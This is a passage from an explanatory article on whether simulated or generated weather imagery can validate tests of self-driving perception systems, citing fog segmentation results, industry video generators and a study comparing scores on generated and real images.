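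They then trained both networks further on altered images and tested them in weather rendered by the simulators. In fog, the segmentation score rose from 0.365 to 0.520, and the number of failed drives on 15 roads fell from 12 to 6. The clear-weather score also rose, from 0.663 to 0.718, so some of the gain may come from the additional road scenes used in this training. Both the training and the test images were artificial, and Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that the improvement may not carry over to real roads.

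Companies have moved from altering single images to generating whole drives. In 2025 Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, described GAIA-2, a video generator whose settings include weather and time of day. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Drive-Dreams, from the same year, turns a recorded or designed traffic scene into videos under different weather and lighting. NVIDIA reports that adding such videos to the training data improved lane and vehicle detection. In February 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, presented a simulator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 that generates camera and lidar data. Its examples include snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and an encounter with a tornado.

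These publications mainly offer evidence of realism, control and better training. A training gain is not enough to validate a test, as the ACDC results show. Training on night photographs improved performance in fog, but nobody would use night photographs to measure performance in fog. To validate a generated fog test, a developer would have to publish how often the same driving system fails in generated fog and in real fog on comparable roads.

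The study by Loiseau and colleagues comes closest to this among the car-industry work described here. Most of them worked at valeo.ai, the research laboratory of the car-parts supplier Valeo, and they published how closely scores on generated images matched scores on real ones for all 40 networks. These were public research networks that label single images, not products that drive cars. Loiseau and colleagues recommend generated weather as the first step of validation, to discard weak prototypes before paying for real drives. This requires only a rough ranking, which their results support for night, rain and snow, and for fog with the larger generator.
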